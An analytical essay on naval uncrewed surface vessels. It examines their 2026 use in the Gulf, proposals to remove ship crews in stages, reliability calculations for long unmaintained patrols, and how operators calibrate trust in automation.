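On 8 June 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an American Apache helicopter went down off the coast of Oman. President Trump said Iran had shot it down. Task Force 59 sent one of Saronic's small Corsair boats, which it had begun using in the region in March. The two pilots climbed aboard, and the boat carried them to another spot on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them up. According to Central Command (CENTCOM), the US military's regional headquarters, they were safe within about two hours.

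People made the important decisions. A CENTCOM spokesman quoted in TWZ's *This Is The Corsair Drone Boat That Plucked The Downed Apache Crew* said the Navy's regional command and the Army's 82nd Airborne Division led the rescue and used the Corsair because it was the closest and quickest option. He said units had practised such a rescue, though not in quite this form. TWZ adds that human operators stay connected to Corsairs by data link during operations. CENTCOM has not disclosed how much of the route the operators steered.

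DefenseScoop's *Autonomous Corsair maritime drone rescues US military pilots after crash near Oman* (2026) reported that CENTCOM credited the boat with both finding the pilots and picking them up. CENTCOM has not said how precisely the rescuers already knew the pilots' position. If they knew it closely, the boat's job was a short voyage to a known point, which is much easier than searching the sea for two people in the water.

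The pilots did the most delicate part of the rescue themselves by climbing aboard. An unconscious pilot would have needed someone to lift him and perhaps treat him, and Stars and Stripes (2026) lists the absence of medics among the limits of such rescues. Within those limits, the rescue was a success because it spared a helicopter crew from flying within reach of Iranian fire.

### The strike on Bandar Abbas

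On 12 July three Corsairs carrying explosives hit a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas, Iran's main naval base on the Strait of Hormuz. It was the first time American forces had used sea drones in combat, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026). CENTCOM chose the target, and a defence official told USNI News that the command ran the attack directly, without Task Force 59 or the Navy.

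New Atlas' *US makes historic drone boat strike in Iran* (2026) described the boats as approaching under autonomous control and credited the attack to Task Force 59. CENTCOM's announcement supports neither claim, as it leaves out who or what steered the boats. The video includes footage from the bow of one boat during its final approach, which the boat presumably transmitted before it blew up. At least one Corsair therefore probably had a working link close to the pier, so a person could have been steering it.

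The result is uncertain too. CENTCOM said the attack had reduced Iran's ability to attack merchant ships. Its video shows a small submarine hanging from a gantry before the strike, but ends just after the explosions without showing any damage. CENTCOM had an aircraft filming overhead, so it could probably judge the physical damage. It is much harder to judge whether Iran attacked fewer merchant ships as a result, and CENTCOM made its claim only a day after the strike.

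The opposition may have been weak, since American aircraft had already destroyed radars, air defences and drone launchers around the port. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Forces Use Unmanned Bomb Boat to Attack Iranian Shipyard* (2026) infers from the choice to attack in daylight that boats could move there fairly freely, and that CENTCOM saw a good place to try a new weapon. But the pier's location shows that the Corsairs got deep inside a defended naval base. The method doesn't require advanced software. Houthi fighters in Yemen damaged a Saudi frigate with an unmanned boat in 2017, killing two of the frigate's crew.

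### Clearing the Strait of Hormuz

The most complicated operation was clearing the mines that Iran began laying in the Strait of Hormuz in April. The work took about four months, was done mostly at night, and involved searching the seabed, deciding which objects were mines, and removing or destroying them. Iranian missiles and drones threatened the area throughout.

Officials disagree about who deserves credit for clearing the mines from the Hormuz shipping lanes. Binnie's *CENTCOM commander says mines cleared from Hormuz shipping lanes* reports that Admiral Cooper, by then the head of CENTCOM, credited Navy divers, Navy SEALs and air power. Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, later said the job would have been impossible without underwater drones. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that the drones located more than 100 suspicious objects and that private contractors removed or detonated the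 mines.

Most of these statements are consistent with the most detailed account, *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. According to the report, unmanned boats and underwater vehicles searched with high-resolution sonar. Divers in inflatable boats then approached a suspected mine, attached an explosive charge and set it off. Robotic craft could also destroy mines. So machines did much of the dangerous searching, while people planned the operation and did at least some of the work of destroying mines. None of the accounts explains whether software or a person judged which sonar images showed a mine.

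Trump announced on 25 August that all mines were gone from the international waters of the Strait of Hormuz. Three days later, Cooper claimed only that the recognised shipping routes were clear. He did not say how many mines his forces had removed, and the state of the rest of the strait was unclear (Slayton, 2026, *Navy has cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz, CENTCOM says*). Iran's deputy foreign minister replied that only Iran knew where the mines were.

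The estimate used in mine hunting shows why the missing number matters. IMO said in June that there were about 80 mines in the main shipping lanes. Suppose American teams destroyed 80 and had a 95% chance of removing each mine. If every possible number of mines was equally likely beforehand, the expected number left is 81 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about four. At a 99% chance, it is still 0.8. Claiming that every mine is gone therefore requires either extremely thorough work or good intelligence about how many Iran laid.

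That intelligence may exist, since the United States watched the strait closely. The lack of any confirmed mine strike is also reassuring, although Iran claimed on 31 August that a supertanker had hit two mines. Shipping executives told the Financial Times they were confident about the southern route near Oman but less sure about the strait as a whole.

Cleared water can also be mined again. On 30 August American forces struck rocket launchers on an Iranian island. The US military said the launchers were about to fire new mines into the water. *Iran claims US underwater drone seizure* (Stephen N R, 2026) reports that Iran claimed in September to have captured an American REMUS 600 underwater drone. If the claim is true, Iranian engineers could study how the drone searches for mines.

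### Seahawk and the carrier group

Seahawk comes closest to the large unmanned ships that navies now want. It is 42 metres long and displaces 145 tons. In autumn 2026 it deployed with an American carrier group, which no unmanned vessel too large to stow on another ship had done before. The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) says the carrier Theodore Roosevelt left San Diego in late September, while The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* gives 8 October.

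Cao announced the deployment on 14 October without naming the vessel, but a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg it was Seahawk. "Imagine having more guns out there," Cao told his audience. But Seahawk was unarmed when the Navy received it in 2021. It carried surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines, and the Navy has not disclosed what it carries now. The plan in January was for Seahawk and Sea Hunter to leave their experimental role. *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year* (Fletcher, 2026) describes their job as surveillance.

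The Navy prepared for the deployment in stages. Sailors from the Roosevelt operated Seahawk during an exercise near Hawaii, and the destroyer Chafee practised refuelling at sea with it. The carrier group is due to take part in Keen Sword 2027, an exercise with Japan, according to SlashGear's *US Navy Deploys First Strike Group Equipped With A 'Large-Size' Drone Ship* (2026).

Deploying Seahawk with a carrier group is sensible for a prototype, because the group has plenty of people to supervise it and ships to help when something breaks. But because of that support, we could learn little from a successful voyage about how Seahawk would operate alone. The published accounts cover its departure and possible uses, but not which tasks it has been given, how often people have intervened, or whether it has operated out of contact.

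### How the operations compare

| Operation | Length | Main tasks | Opposition | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's attack boats | One trip per boat | Reach a target and explode | Russian defences and jamming | Chose targets and guided boats |
| Ranger's missile launch | One test | Fire a missile | None | Undisclosed |
| Fifth and Fourth Fleet surveillance | Up to nine months | Watch and report | Mostly ships avoiding notice | Decided how to respond |
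| Corsair rescue | About two hours | Find and carry two pilots | Risk of Iranian fire | Chose the boat and supervised it |
| Bandar Abbas strike | One trip per boat | Reach a pier and explode | Weakened by airstrikes | Chose the target; steering undisclosed |
| Hormuz mine clearance | About four months | Search, identify and destroy | Hidden mines, missiles and drones | Planned the work and placed charges |
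| Seahawk's deployment | From autumn 2026 | Undisclosed | None reported | Undisclosed |

As far as is publicly known, no unmanned vessel in these operations ran a long mission with several competing goals without supervision. The attacks were short and had a single goal. Surveillance lasted for months, but the craft mainly had to watch and report. Mine clearance was long, dangerous and varied, and people divided it into jobs that a machine or a diver could do.

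This record fits the claim that missions are harder to hand over than navigation, but it doesn't prove it. Commanders in the Gulf had working links and trained operators, so they had little reason to let a boat operate autonomously. They may have kept control out of caution when the software could have done more. Secret operations could also have used more autonomy than the public ones.

### What the operations prove

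Some American officials see the Gulf operations as proof that unmanned vessels are the way forward. Shortal, the Defense Innovation Unit official who wants to cut crewed programmes, cited the Corsair rescue and the Bandar Abbas strike, together with Ukraine, as evidence for this view before the commission on the Navy's future, Military Times reported. *When it Comes to Autonomous Boats*, a MarineLink essay, argues more modestly that Congress had asked the Navy to demonstrate that its drone boats did something useful, and the Navy now has two examples from a war.

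A commander who needs to hit a pier or collect two pilots doesn't care whether software or a sailor steers, as long as nobody else has to go into danger, and the boats have met that standard. There is also some evidence that they can operate independently. gCaptain's *Billion-Dollar USV Builder Saronic Scores Operational Milestone in Oman Rescue* reports that earlier in 2026 eight Corsairs covered more than 4,500 nautical miles between them in a trial that included work without communications. But those runs consisted of harbour transits, patrols and loitering, and the article mentions no enemy.

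Parker objects that planners are applying the lessons of small boats to very different ships. Industry concepts for Britain's uncrewed vessels are for ships 80 to 100 metres long that displace 2,000 to 3,000 tonnes, and the Royal Navy would need them to stay at sea for long periods. The navy also wants sea control, which Ukraine's boats did not have to provide. Sea control means being able to use the sea as well as denying it to an enemy.

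She sees three practical problems. Machinery needs constant maintenance at sea, and missiles need controlled storage conditions and regular attention. A ship is an easy target without defences, but adding them raises its cost and gives it more equipment to maintain. Coordinating the ships and authorising attacks depends on radio links that an enemy will try to jam. Better mission software would help only with the last problem, and only if a government were willing to let it act alone.

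Admiral Caudle raised a related objection about distance. Unmanned systems may have proved themselves on land in Ukraine, he said, but "go try pulling that off" across 5,000 nautical miles of Pacific, as Shephard Media reported. A Corsair's maximum range is about 1,000 nautical miles, so a larger ship would have to carry it most of the way. Saronic's much bigger Marauder is designed to travel 4,100 nautical miles with a full load, which is still not far enough without refuelling.

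Distance is the easier part of Caudle's objection to answer. Four medium vessels have already spent five months in the Indo-Pacific, and Seahawk has practised refuelling at sea. No public test has shown how they would perform on arrival, with an enemy jamming their links and hunting them. The Navy would learn little about that from more harbour strikes. A better test would be for Seahawk to spend a week out of contact, searching for a submarine that was trying to evade it. Crewed ships would then check Seahawk's report against the submarine's log.

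## Minimally crewed ships as a step towards unmanned ones

Around 2022, Admiral Michael Gilday, then head of the US Navy, distinguished between navigating and completing a mission. The Navy's four large prototypes had covered 41,000 nautical miles autonomously, and he was pleased with how well they followed the COLREGs. But according to Seapower's *CNO*, he said that expecting a ship to come back from a mission and report "mission complete" was "a different problem set". He added that unmanned ships might have to be "minimally manned for a while".

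A minimally crewed ship is a highly automated ship that carries a few people to repair it, watch over it or take control. An optionally crewed ship can sail with a small crew or none. Either type would let a navy send a ship on real missions before trusting it to operate without a crew.

### Removing the crew one job at a time

The ship first sails with a small crew, who leave as much as possible to the machinery and software and record every time they have to step in. Engineers use this record to automate whatever the crew did most often. The ship then sails with fewer people, and the navy repeats the process until nobody is left aboard. The number of trouble-free voyages that should come before each crew reduction depends on how much risk the navy will accept.

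Suppose six people sail on several submarine patrols and record 40 interventions. They clear clogged fuel filters 24 times, restart a frozen sonar computer nine times, correct the software's classification of a contact five times, and decide how to answer a foreign patrol boat twice. Engineers can add a second filter that takes over when the first one clogs, and a program that restarts the computer. Those two changes would eliminate 33 of the 40 interventions, and perhaps the need for four of the six people. The other seven interventions required judgement about the mission, so the last two people would be much harder to remove than the first four.

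In 2019, Rear Admiral Ron Boxall, then the US Navy's director of surface warfare, said of the Navy's future large and medium vessels, "I expect it won't be immediately unmanned," Military Times reported. The Navy would design them to carry people in the near term, then "maybe" move towards fully unmanned ships as the technology matured and the Navy better understood how to use them. He also wanted time to win the trust of the Coast Guard, which enforces the navigation rules in American waters.

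That autumn, the defence company Thales UK proposed a ship based on the same idea. Its TX concept was a three-hulled vessel 230 feet (70 metres) long, according to Popular Science's *Autonomous ships could be the new pawns on the naval chessboard*. It would sail first with 15 to 30 people, then with fewer than 15, and finally with none. "You take people off as trust is built up," said Sam McBriar, the company's head of maritime strategy and marketing.

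A navy can also test the software on ships it already has. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Embrace the Fuzzy Line Between Automation and Optional Manning* (2020) pointed out that the Navy was adding software for unmanned vessels to the code library behind Aegis, the combat system on its destroyers. The same programs could assist a crew or let a large ship sail without one. According to Defense News' *US Navy adopts new strategy prioritizing ‘the building blocks’ of unmanned tech*, Tom Reynolds of the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls suggested running such software in the background on crewed ships. It would generate data for engineers to assess and help a tired or overwhelmed bridge team. Reynolds thought the crews of two American destroyers had been in that state before their collisions.

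Engineers could test software's judgement cheaply by running it alongside the crew of an existing ship. Each time a destroyer's sonar team classifies a contact, engineers could compare the team's answer with the software's, without building a new ship or removing anyone from an old one. But this would not show whether the pumps on a new type of vessel will run for a month without anyone maintaining them.

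### What a few repairers are worth

Philippe Goubault of the French shipbuilder Naval Group told Popular Science that maintenance was the main obstacle to autonomous warships. He said that alarms go off every ten minutes on a ship and that people aboard can check them. At that rate, a 30-day voyage produces 4,320 alarms, and on an unmanned ship, sensor data is the only way to tell which ones matter.

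The value of a repair crew is easy to estimate with some illustrative figures. Suppose a ship suffers one mission-ending failure every 1,000 hours on average, and that failures are equally likely at any time. The chance that it lasts T hours without one is exp(−T/1000). For 30 days, or 720 hours, this is exp(−0.72), or 49%. If people aboard can repair a fraction q of the failures in time, only the rest end the mission, and the chance becomes:

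exp(−(1 − q)T/1000)

If the crew repairs four out of five failures, the chance of lasting 30 days is exp(−0.144), or 87%. The table gives the results for other voyages and crews.

| Failures repaired aboard | 10 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 49% | 12% |
| Half | 89% | 70% | 34% |
| Four in five | 95% | 87% | 65% |

Repairing four in five failures has the same effect as making the machinery five times as reliable. The difference is modest on the ten-day patrol but very large over three months.

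Designers can add spare machinery instead. If the ship has two complete, independent sets and needs only one, its chance of lasting 30 days rises from 49% to 74%. With three sets it is 86%, about the same as with one set and the repair crew. But the sets are rarely independent in practice, because one tank of dirty fuel can stop every engine.

Assuming a constant failure rate also makes an unmanned ship look more reliable than it is, since machinery fails more often when nobody maintains it. *Broken Drone, Far from Home* (Justice, 2026) lists the work that medium and large unmanned vessels still need, including cleaning oil filters, replacing gaskets, scraping off barnacles, calibrating sensors and replacing the metal blocks that corrode in place of the hull. A crew can do much of this on station, but an unmanned vessel has to go to a port for it. If the port is 3,000 nautical miles away,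 the round trip takes about 18 days at 14 knots. A vessel that needs maintenance every 30 days would spend only 12 of them on patrol.

Justice, a US Navy officer, wants small repair sites in many friendly ports, which would shorten trips for repairs. That could make unmanned ships much more useful without putting anyone aboard. The sites would also require visas for technicians, customs clearance for parts and agreements with host countries, some of which don't accept the American view that an unmanned vessel has the legal immunity of a warship.

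### Thirty days without a human hand

The US Congress withheld money over concerns about machinery. For fiscal 2021, it cut $370 million from the $464 million the Pentagon had requested for unmanned surface vessels and demanded more testing, according to Klare. Rear Admiral Paul Schlise, a later director of surface warfare, shared the concern. He asked reporters whether any had seen a ship's propulsion plant run for 45 days without a person touching it, Defense News reported.

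By late 2024, six engine systems had each completed a 720-hour test in which nobody could maintain or repair them, according to NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program* (2024). NAVSEA concluded that propulsion systems were mature enough to power an unmanned ship for 30 days.

Passing one such test is weak evidence, because an engine with the illustrative failure rate would pass 49% of the time. Six passes are stronger evidence, because if all six engines failed once every 1,000 hours on average, the chance of them all passing would be only 1.3%. But that calculation assumes no attempts failed, and NAVSEA's announcement lists only successes.

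A "continuous" test of 720 hours without maintenance may include fewer than 720 hours of running. ComNavOps (2024), in the anonymous blog post *Do You Believe?*, quotes the programme's manager as saying that the engine "can start and stop, but nobody can touch it". The rule is reasonable, since a ship on patrol also stops and restarts its engines. The last 30-day test began on 19 June and ended 78 days later, on 5 September. Some of the extra time may have been preparation, since the first test followed 100 hours of pre-testing. The blogger suspects that the Navy redefined the test after a failure, but offers no evidence of one.

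The test conditions were also easier than those at sea. The first test took place on land and the last at a truck company's site in Utah, and neither reproduced months of salt air and rolling. A ship also needs more than an engine, and the failure rates of its systems add up. If the engine, generator, steering, cooling and fuel system each fail once every 5,000 hours on average, and the ship needs all five, it will have a mission-ending failure every 1,000 hours on average. A ship with an excellent engine can therefore still be unlikely to finish a long patrol.

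A December 2025 law keeps the 30-day standard. According to the Congressional Research Service, every contract for medium or large unmanned vessels must require a 720-hour demonstration without maintenance, on land or at sea, and the Navy can't accept delivery until the builder has passed. The wording appears to let the builder test either the propulsion or the electrical system, so a ship could meet the requirement with one of them untested.

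This requirement is far more demanding than the roughly 26-hour run that the Navy used to choose among medium vessels in 2026. A ship that averages one failure every 1,000 hours would complete that run 97% of the time, and a ship that averages one every 100 hours would still complete it 77% of the time. So although the run could test navigation, it could hardly distinguish a ship fit for a month at sea from one fit for a few days.

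### What became of the optionally crewed ships

By 2018, the US Navy was considering "optionally unmanned" ships, partly because of concerns about repair and capture. An enemy can board a slow ship more easily than it can catch an aircraft or an underwater drone, according to Ocean News' *U.S. Navy to Field ‘Optionally Unmanned’ Vessels*. Because of that risk, the Navy would put mostly surveillance equipment on a ship with nobody aboard, rather than a full load of missiles.

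The large American vessel was meant to be that missile ship, and the Congressional Research Service suggested calling it "lightly manned" because the plan was to put a few people aboard. But Clark noted in *Pentagon Needs To Go Faster — And Slower — On Unmanned Systems* that it could house sailors for only a few days, although the Navy said they might help with navigation, repairs and defence. A crew that leaves after a few days can get a ship out of harbour but can't keep its engines running for months. The Cipher Brief reported that by 2025 Admiral Caudle was calling the large vessel "mission-restricted and unaffordable".

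Trials of the existing prototypes relied on people more than the word "unmanned" suggests. The first two ships of the Pentagon's Ghost Fleet Overlord project, Ranger and Nomad, carried riding crews, who watch over a ship while it steers itself. The ships sailed from the Gulf Coast through the Panama Canal to California, voyages of 4,400 and 4,700 miles. Defense News described the voyages as "almost entirely in autonomous mode", so people must have taken over for some of the way. The account doesn't include how often they did so or why, which would be useful for the staging proposal.

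Sea Hunter also had help when it crossed to Hawaii and back. An observer told Popular Science that another vessel apparently accompanied it and that somebody went aboard every day to check on it. Carr, the retired admiral whose company built the ship, wrote that nobody touched it on the way home. Both accounts could be true if the daily visits happened only on the outward leg, or if the visitors only looked. Sea Hunter's builder told Defense Daily that the ship later operated autonomously for more than 2,000 nautical miles during a large Pacific exercise in the summer of 2026.

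Australia adopted the idea later than the United States. In 2024, it announced that it planned to develop six large, optionally crewed ships armed with missiles, with American help. It had also refitted a retired patrol boat, renamed Sentinel, to test remote and autonomous operation. When the United States ended its separate programme, Australia lost the obvious model for its six ships.

| Ship | Plan for people | Status |
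|---|---|---|
| Thales TX | 15 to 30, then fewer than 15, then none | A concept in 2019 |
| US large vessel | A few at first | Merged with the medium vessel in 2025; the Navy cancelled the combined programme in 2026 |
| Ghost Fleet Overlord ships | Riding crews during trials | Ranger and a later ship, Mariner, remain in use |
| Australia's large ships | A small crew or none | Six planned as of 2024 |
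| Sentinel | Remote and autonomous trials | A converted patrol boat, not a warship for the fleet |
| Defiant | None at any stage | A prototype due to pass to the US Navy in fiscal 2026 |

American policy changed quickly. In January 2025, Rear Admiral William Daly, who then headed surface warfare, said that "the optionally crewed future needs to arrive sooner", according to The War Zone's *Navy To Simplify Drone Ship Plans, Focus On Containerized Payloads*. In August, Captain Garrett Miller, who oversaw the Navy's experimental unmanned fleet, told a U.S. Naval Institute event, "We definitely want unmanned. Period." (Smith, 2025, *Navy Shifts Toward Fully Unmanned Surface Fleet*, citing USNI News). At the same event, Captain Matt Lewis, who managed the unmanned ship programme, said that accommodating crews made the ships more complex and expensive.

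Congress then wrote the preference into law in a December 2025 act. According to the Congressional Research Service, the act barred the Navy from ordering the first version of its merged vessel until it certified that the design would work "without human support systems". Three months later, the Navy cancelled that programme in favour of the marketplace. Because the restriction names the cancelled programme, it may not apply to the vessels that replaced that programme, but the Navy has shown no sign of wanting to bring back crew berths.

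### The case for leaving people ashore

*Get the People Off the Boat* (Wirtz, 2025) makes the fullest argument against the staging proposal. Wirtz, a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, compares crewed "autonomous" ships with the French army's first machine gun, the mitrailleuse. In the war of 1870, the French placed it with the artillery, behind the front line. Its crews had trouble seeing where their shots landed from there, and the gun achieved little despite its great potential. He thinks navies will make a similar mistake if they treat an unmanned vessel as a small version of an ordinary warship.

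Wirtz argues mainly that one design choice leads to others. A ship that can carry people has to be more complex and more survivable, which makes it more expensive. The navy then buys fewer of them and wants each to do several jobs, which raises the price again, and commanders become reluctant to lose them. The navy has then given up the main advantage of an unmanned vessel, that a commander can deliberately send it where it will probably sink. Wirtz would build each type for one job and expect it to last only five to seven years. An admiral could send a missile vessel forward as a decoy once it had fired all its missiles, but would not do this with a destroyer.

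In *The Coming Ghost Fleet*, Brad Martin of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, says that an optionally crewed ship still needs refrigeration, air conditioning, water, a galley and berths. The US Navy pays for these even on voyages when nobody uses them. Rear Admiral Lorin Selby, then the Navy's chief engineer for ship design, thought the Navy couldn't afford an unmanned vessel that looked "more like a manned thing", according to Shephard Media's *US Navy stresses simplicity in unmanned vessel design*.

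Wirtz estimated that the Navy could buy at least 30 large armed unmanned vessels for the price of one frigate, about $1.2 billion. A year later, it ordered 30 medium vessels for almost exactly that amount. The two are not fully comparable, because he assumed that each vessel would carry ten anti-ship missiles, and the Navy did not say in its announcement that the $40 million price per vessel includes any weapons. Still, his estimate for the vessels themselves was realistic.

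Defiant shows how far a designer can go without a crew to consider. The ship is 180 feet long and displaces 240 metric tons. It has no passageways for people, so it is only as wide as its largest piece of equipment requires, its programme manager told Taylor. Small yards that normally look after yachts, tugs and workboats can build and maintain it. DARPA designed it to operate without any loss of performance in sea state five, with waves of up to about four metres. These advantages depend on the machinery lasting, because there is no sailor aboard to fix even a ten-minute fault and hardly any space for one to work.

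The reliability figures can be used to estimate the monetary value of a repair crew. Suppose a vessel without berths costs $40 million and has a 49% chance of lasting 30 days, while a version with a repair crew has an 87% chance. If the navy needs ships that are still working on the thirtieth day, it could pay up to $71 million for each crewed ship before buying more of the cheaper ones became the better choice. If every day on station is equally useful, the limit is about $52 million, because a ship that breaks down in the third week has already done two weeks' work.

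These limits leave out wages and, above all, the danger to the crew. Including both would strengthen Wirtz's case. But the calculation also leaves out the risk that a cheap ship could break down while carrying missiles and secret equipment, which whoever finds it could take.

His argument is most convincing for simple jobs. A missile carrier that sails with a destroyer and fires on command makes few decisions, so removing its crew loses little. He says much less about who decides what to do when a mission goes wrong. Martin accepts the economic case but thought there would be times when "you might feel better having a person there", such as boarding operations, diplomatic incidents and situations with unclear rules of engagement. He also suggested remote monitoring when that was a concern, though this depends on a working communications link.

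### The lesson of the littoral combat ship

Those who want to keep sailors aboard can cite the littoral combat ship, a small, fast warship for coastal waters that the US Navy built to sail with a core crew of 40. The frigates it was meant to replace carried 176. In *The Unplanned Costs of an Unmanned Fleet*, Panter and Falcone (2021) consider it the closest real test of what would happen in an unmanned fleet. Panter is a former naval officer, and Falcone was the chief engineer of a littoral combat ship at the time.

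The Navy expected the small crew to save money and let it buy more ships. Instead, much of the work moved ashore. With fewer sailors to maintain them, the ships needed complex equipment that only its manufacturers fully understood, and the manufacturers kept close control of the manuals, parts and tools. The core crew eventually grew by 25%, and the number of shore support staff tripled. The Navy reduced its planned purchase from 55 ships to 32 in 2014, and later retired four early.

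The small crews also missed problems. On one version of the ship, engines failed repeatedly and no one noticed at first, because too few people were available to inspect the machinery spaces. In 2016, the crew of the USS Fort Worth badly damaged its engines while the ship's leaders were occupied with a different fault. Investigators blamed poor supervision and someone doing a task outside their assigned duties, and the commander of the Pacific Fleet drew attention to the size of the crew.

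Panter and Falcone argue that sailors, unlike backup machinery, can take over a simple job when the last backup fails, for example by using a fire extinguisher after the automatic system has stopped working. Sailors can also repair the backups. This matters in battle because an enemy can keep attacking until a ship runs out of spare systems. A crew can restore one of those systems by patching a leaking fire main, but the same leak might be fatal to an unmanned ship. They conclude that the Navy should use unmanned vessels only where surviving the first few salvos matters little, and should expect to pay for more crewed support ships.

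The littoral combat ship is a strong argument against assuming that fewer sailors always means lower costs. It is also an argument against minimally crewed ships, because the Navy had to pay for berths, food and fresh water, yet the crew was too small to maintain the ship. If a crew of six can repair only half the failures instead of four in five, the chance of lasting 30 days falls from 87% to 70%, and the navy still pays for all six bunks. Many of the ship's faults came from its design or installation, and a larger crew would not have prevented those. Wirtz could reasonably reply that the Navy should have chosen either a crew large enough to maintain the ship or no crew at all.

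Clark, of the Hudson Institute, preferred a full crew, at least for the large vessel. He thought the $100 million to $200 million for each unmanned ship would have been better spent on a fully crewed one with a lot of automation. An unmanned ship couldn't defend itself or run for months, so it would have had to stay near crewed ships, which would have undermined the Navy's aim of spreading its missiles out. The vessels the Navy bought in 2026 cost far less, which weakens his objection about cost in their case. He still wanted the Navy to speed up medium unmanned vessels for submarine hunting, where events usually unfold over hours and a person can stay in control.

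### How a crew can spoil the record

The staging proposal depends on an accurate record of what people do aboard, and a good crew can easily make that record misleading. An engineer who hears a pump running rough will fix it before it fails. If the crew logs only the failures it couldn't repair, a ship that would have a mission-ending failure every 1,000 hours without a crew could appear to have one every 5,000. The navy would then remove the crew expecting an 87% chance that the ship would last 30 days, when the actual chance was 49%.

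Sailors on the littoral combat ships developed this sort of knowledge. Panter and Falcone call it "tribal knowledge" and count it as a benefit because it reduced the ships' dependence on contractors. It is also a problem in a crew that is supposed to make itself unnecessary, because a trick that only one engineer knows will never reach the designers and will be lost when that engineer leaves the ship.

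Crews also cause failures, as the Fort Worth's did. If a crew of six repairs four failures in five, making one mission-ending mistake every 5,000 hours would lower the ship's chance of lasting 30 days from 87% to 75%. A fair record would therefore have to include the problems people caused as well as those they prevented.

Keeping the crew attentive is another difficulty. If a serious failure happened once every 1,000 hours, a person standing eight-hour watches would see one about every 125 watches, with little to do in between. People are bad at watching for events this rare. As the automation improves, its supervisors get less practice and may be slower to respond when they have to step in. This shows that monitoring is the wrong job for the crew, but it doesn't justify removing them.

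Practical rules would help with all of this. Before touching a fault, the crew could record it and what would probably have happened if they had left it alone. When there is no danger, they could wait to see whether the software recovers on its own. On some voyages they could stay out of the machinery spaces except in an emergency, which would repeat the 720-hour test at sea with people aboard who could save the ship. They could also practise taking control at unannounced times to maintain the skill. Inspectors would need to compare the log with sensor data and the parts used, because a missing filter could reveal a repair that the crew hadn't recorded.

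### Keeping people in a nearby ship

Britain plans to control its uncrewed vessels from the crewed warships of its Hybrid Navy. This avoids the cost of berths on every vessel and keeps sailors off the ships most likely to sink, while still leaving people nearby when something unexpected happens.

The distance between the ships determines how well this works. If the warship's aerial is 30 metres above the water and the uncrewed vessel's is 10 metres, a direct radio link reaches about 19 nautical miles before the curve of the Earth blocks it. A link this short can use a narrow, weak beam, which is harder to detect or jam than a broad one. A repair team in a 20-knot boat could also cross in about an hour, if the sea was calm enough for them to climb aboard. One team could then serve several vessels, which is much cheaper than a crew on each. The vessels would still need ladders, lighting and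 room to work, so a design as tightly packed as Defiant's would not suit this arrangement.

People who operate an unmanned vessel from a crewed warship still need to be housed there. A MarineLink essay points out that every operator and technician aboard a Navy ship needs a bunk and meals, and creates work for others. If each unmanned vessel needs one person watching it at all times, in three shifts, five vessels fill 15 bunks on the warship. Remote operation saves people only if one operator can safely look after several vessels at once. Panter and Falcone add that more unmanned vessels mean more maintenance work for the crewed ships, which takes them away from other tasks.

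The US Navy has settled on a similar approach. Gassler and Trinque (2026), who then led its unmanned programmes and its surface warfare staff, told the Senate in April 2026 that crewed ships would keep command of the unmanned ones "under the most challenging combat conditions" and that the Navy was not moving towards an exclusively unmanned fleet. A new crewed frigate would take the missions that need people, and medium unmanned vessels would be exposed to more risk. The Navy has therefore dropped the idea of a small crew on each vessel but still wants people to supervise it. Seahawk's deployment with a carrier group follows the same pattern.

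Clark doubts that crewed and unmanned ships work well together. Fabey reports in *Analysis indicates US Navy should shift from teaming manned and unmanned force* that, after a series of war games at the Hudson Institute, Clark argued that combining them "suboptimises" both. The unmanned vessels are limited to areas the warship will enter, and the warship has to stay within their reach. He favoured operations that use only unmanned systems.

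The Type 92, Britain's planned uncrewed submarine hunter, would be a difficult case. Thales UK, which once proposed removing the TX's crew in stages, is now offering an uncrewed design for it with Norway's Kongsberg Maritime, although the Royal Navy has set no requirement or timeline, according to Shephard Media. If a warship has to stay within 19 miles of it, the Type 92 adds little to the area the warship could search alone, and the warship's noise may warn the submarine. Sending the Type 92 hundreds of miles away would cover far more of the North Atlantic, but the repair team couldn't reach it and its software might have to decide what to do about a contact. The navy could increase the distance gradually, and bring the vessel closer again whenever people had to intervene too often.

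## How trust is built in stages and how much evidence each stage needs

Gradually moving an uncrewed vessel farther from its warship makes sense only if the navy has decided beforehand how well the vessel must perform at each distance. Otherwise the distance will depend on people's confidence, which can become very high after a few months without problems.

### Trust that matches reliability

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long distinguished confidence in a system from its reliability. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See define trust as the attitude that a system will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. One of their examples of too much trust is the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who didn't intervene when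 its navigation system malfunctioned in 1995. The ship drifted off course for more than a day before it ran aground.

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called this kind of over-reliance "misuse" in *Humans and Automation* (1997). They used "disuse" for under-use, when people ignore or switch off automation that would have helped them. False alarms are a common cause of disuse. A sonar operator who has checked nine false alarms in one night may dismiss a tenth alarm even if a submarine triggered it.

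To calibrate trust, an operator needs to know when a system is reliable as well as how reliable it is on average. Suppose software labels each sonar contact "submarine" or "not a submarine" and is right 80% of the time. It is right for 95% of contacts in deep water, which make up two-thirds of the total, but for only 50% in shallow water. An operator who accepts every label will be right 80% of the time. If he instead responds to the 80% figure by accepting four labels in five at random and reversing the rest, he will be right only 68% of the time, because most of the labels he reverses will have been correct. An operator who accepts the deep-water labels and uses her own judgement in shallow water will be right 87% of the time, if she can correctly identify 70% of the shallow-water contacts.

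A navy can measure this by playing its operators recordings of contacts whose identity it knows, together with the software's labels, and counting how many wrong labels they accept and how many right ones they reject. Asking operators how much they trust the software would be easier but would reveal much less.

### What ships' officers think

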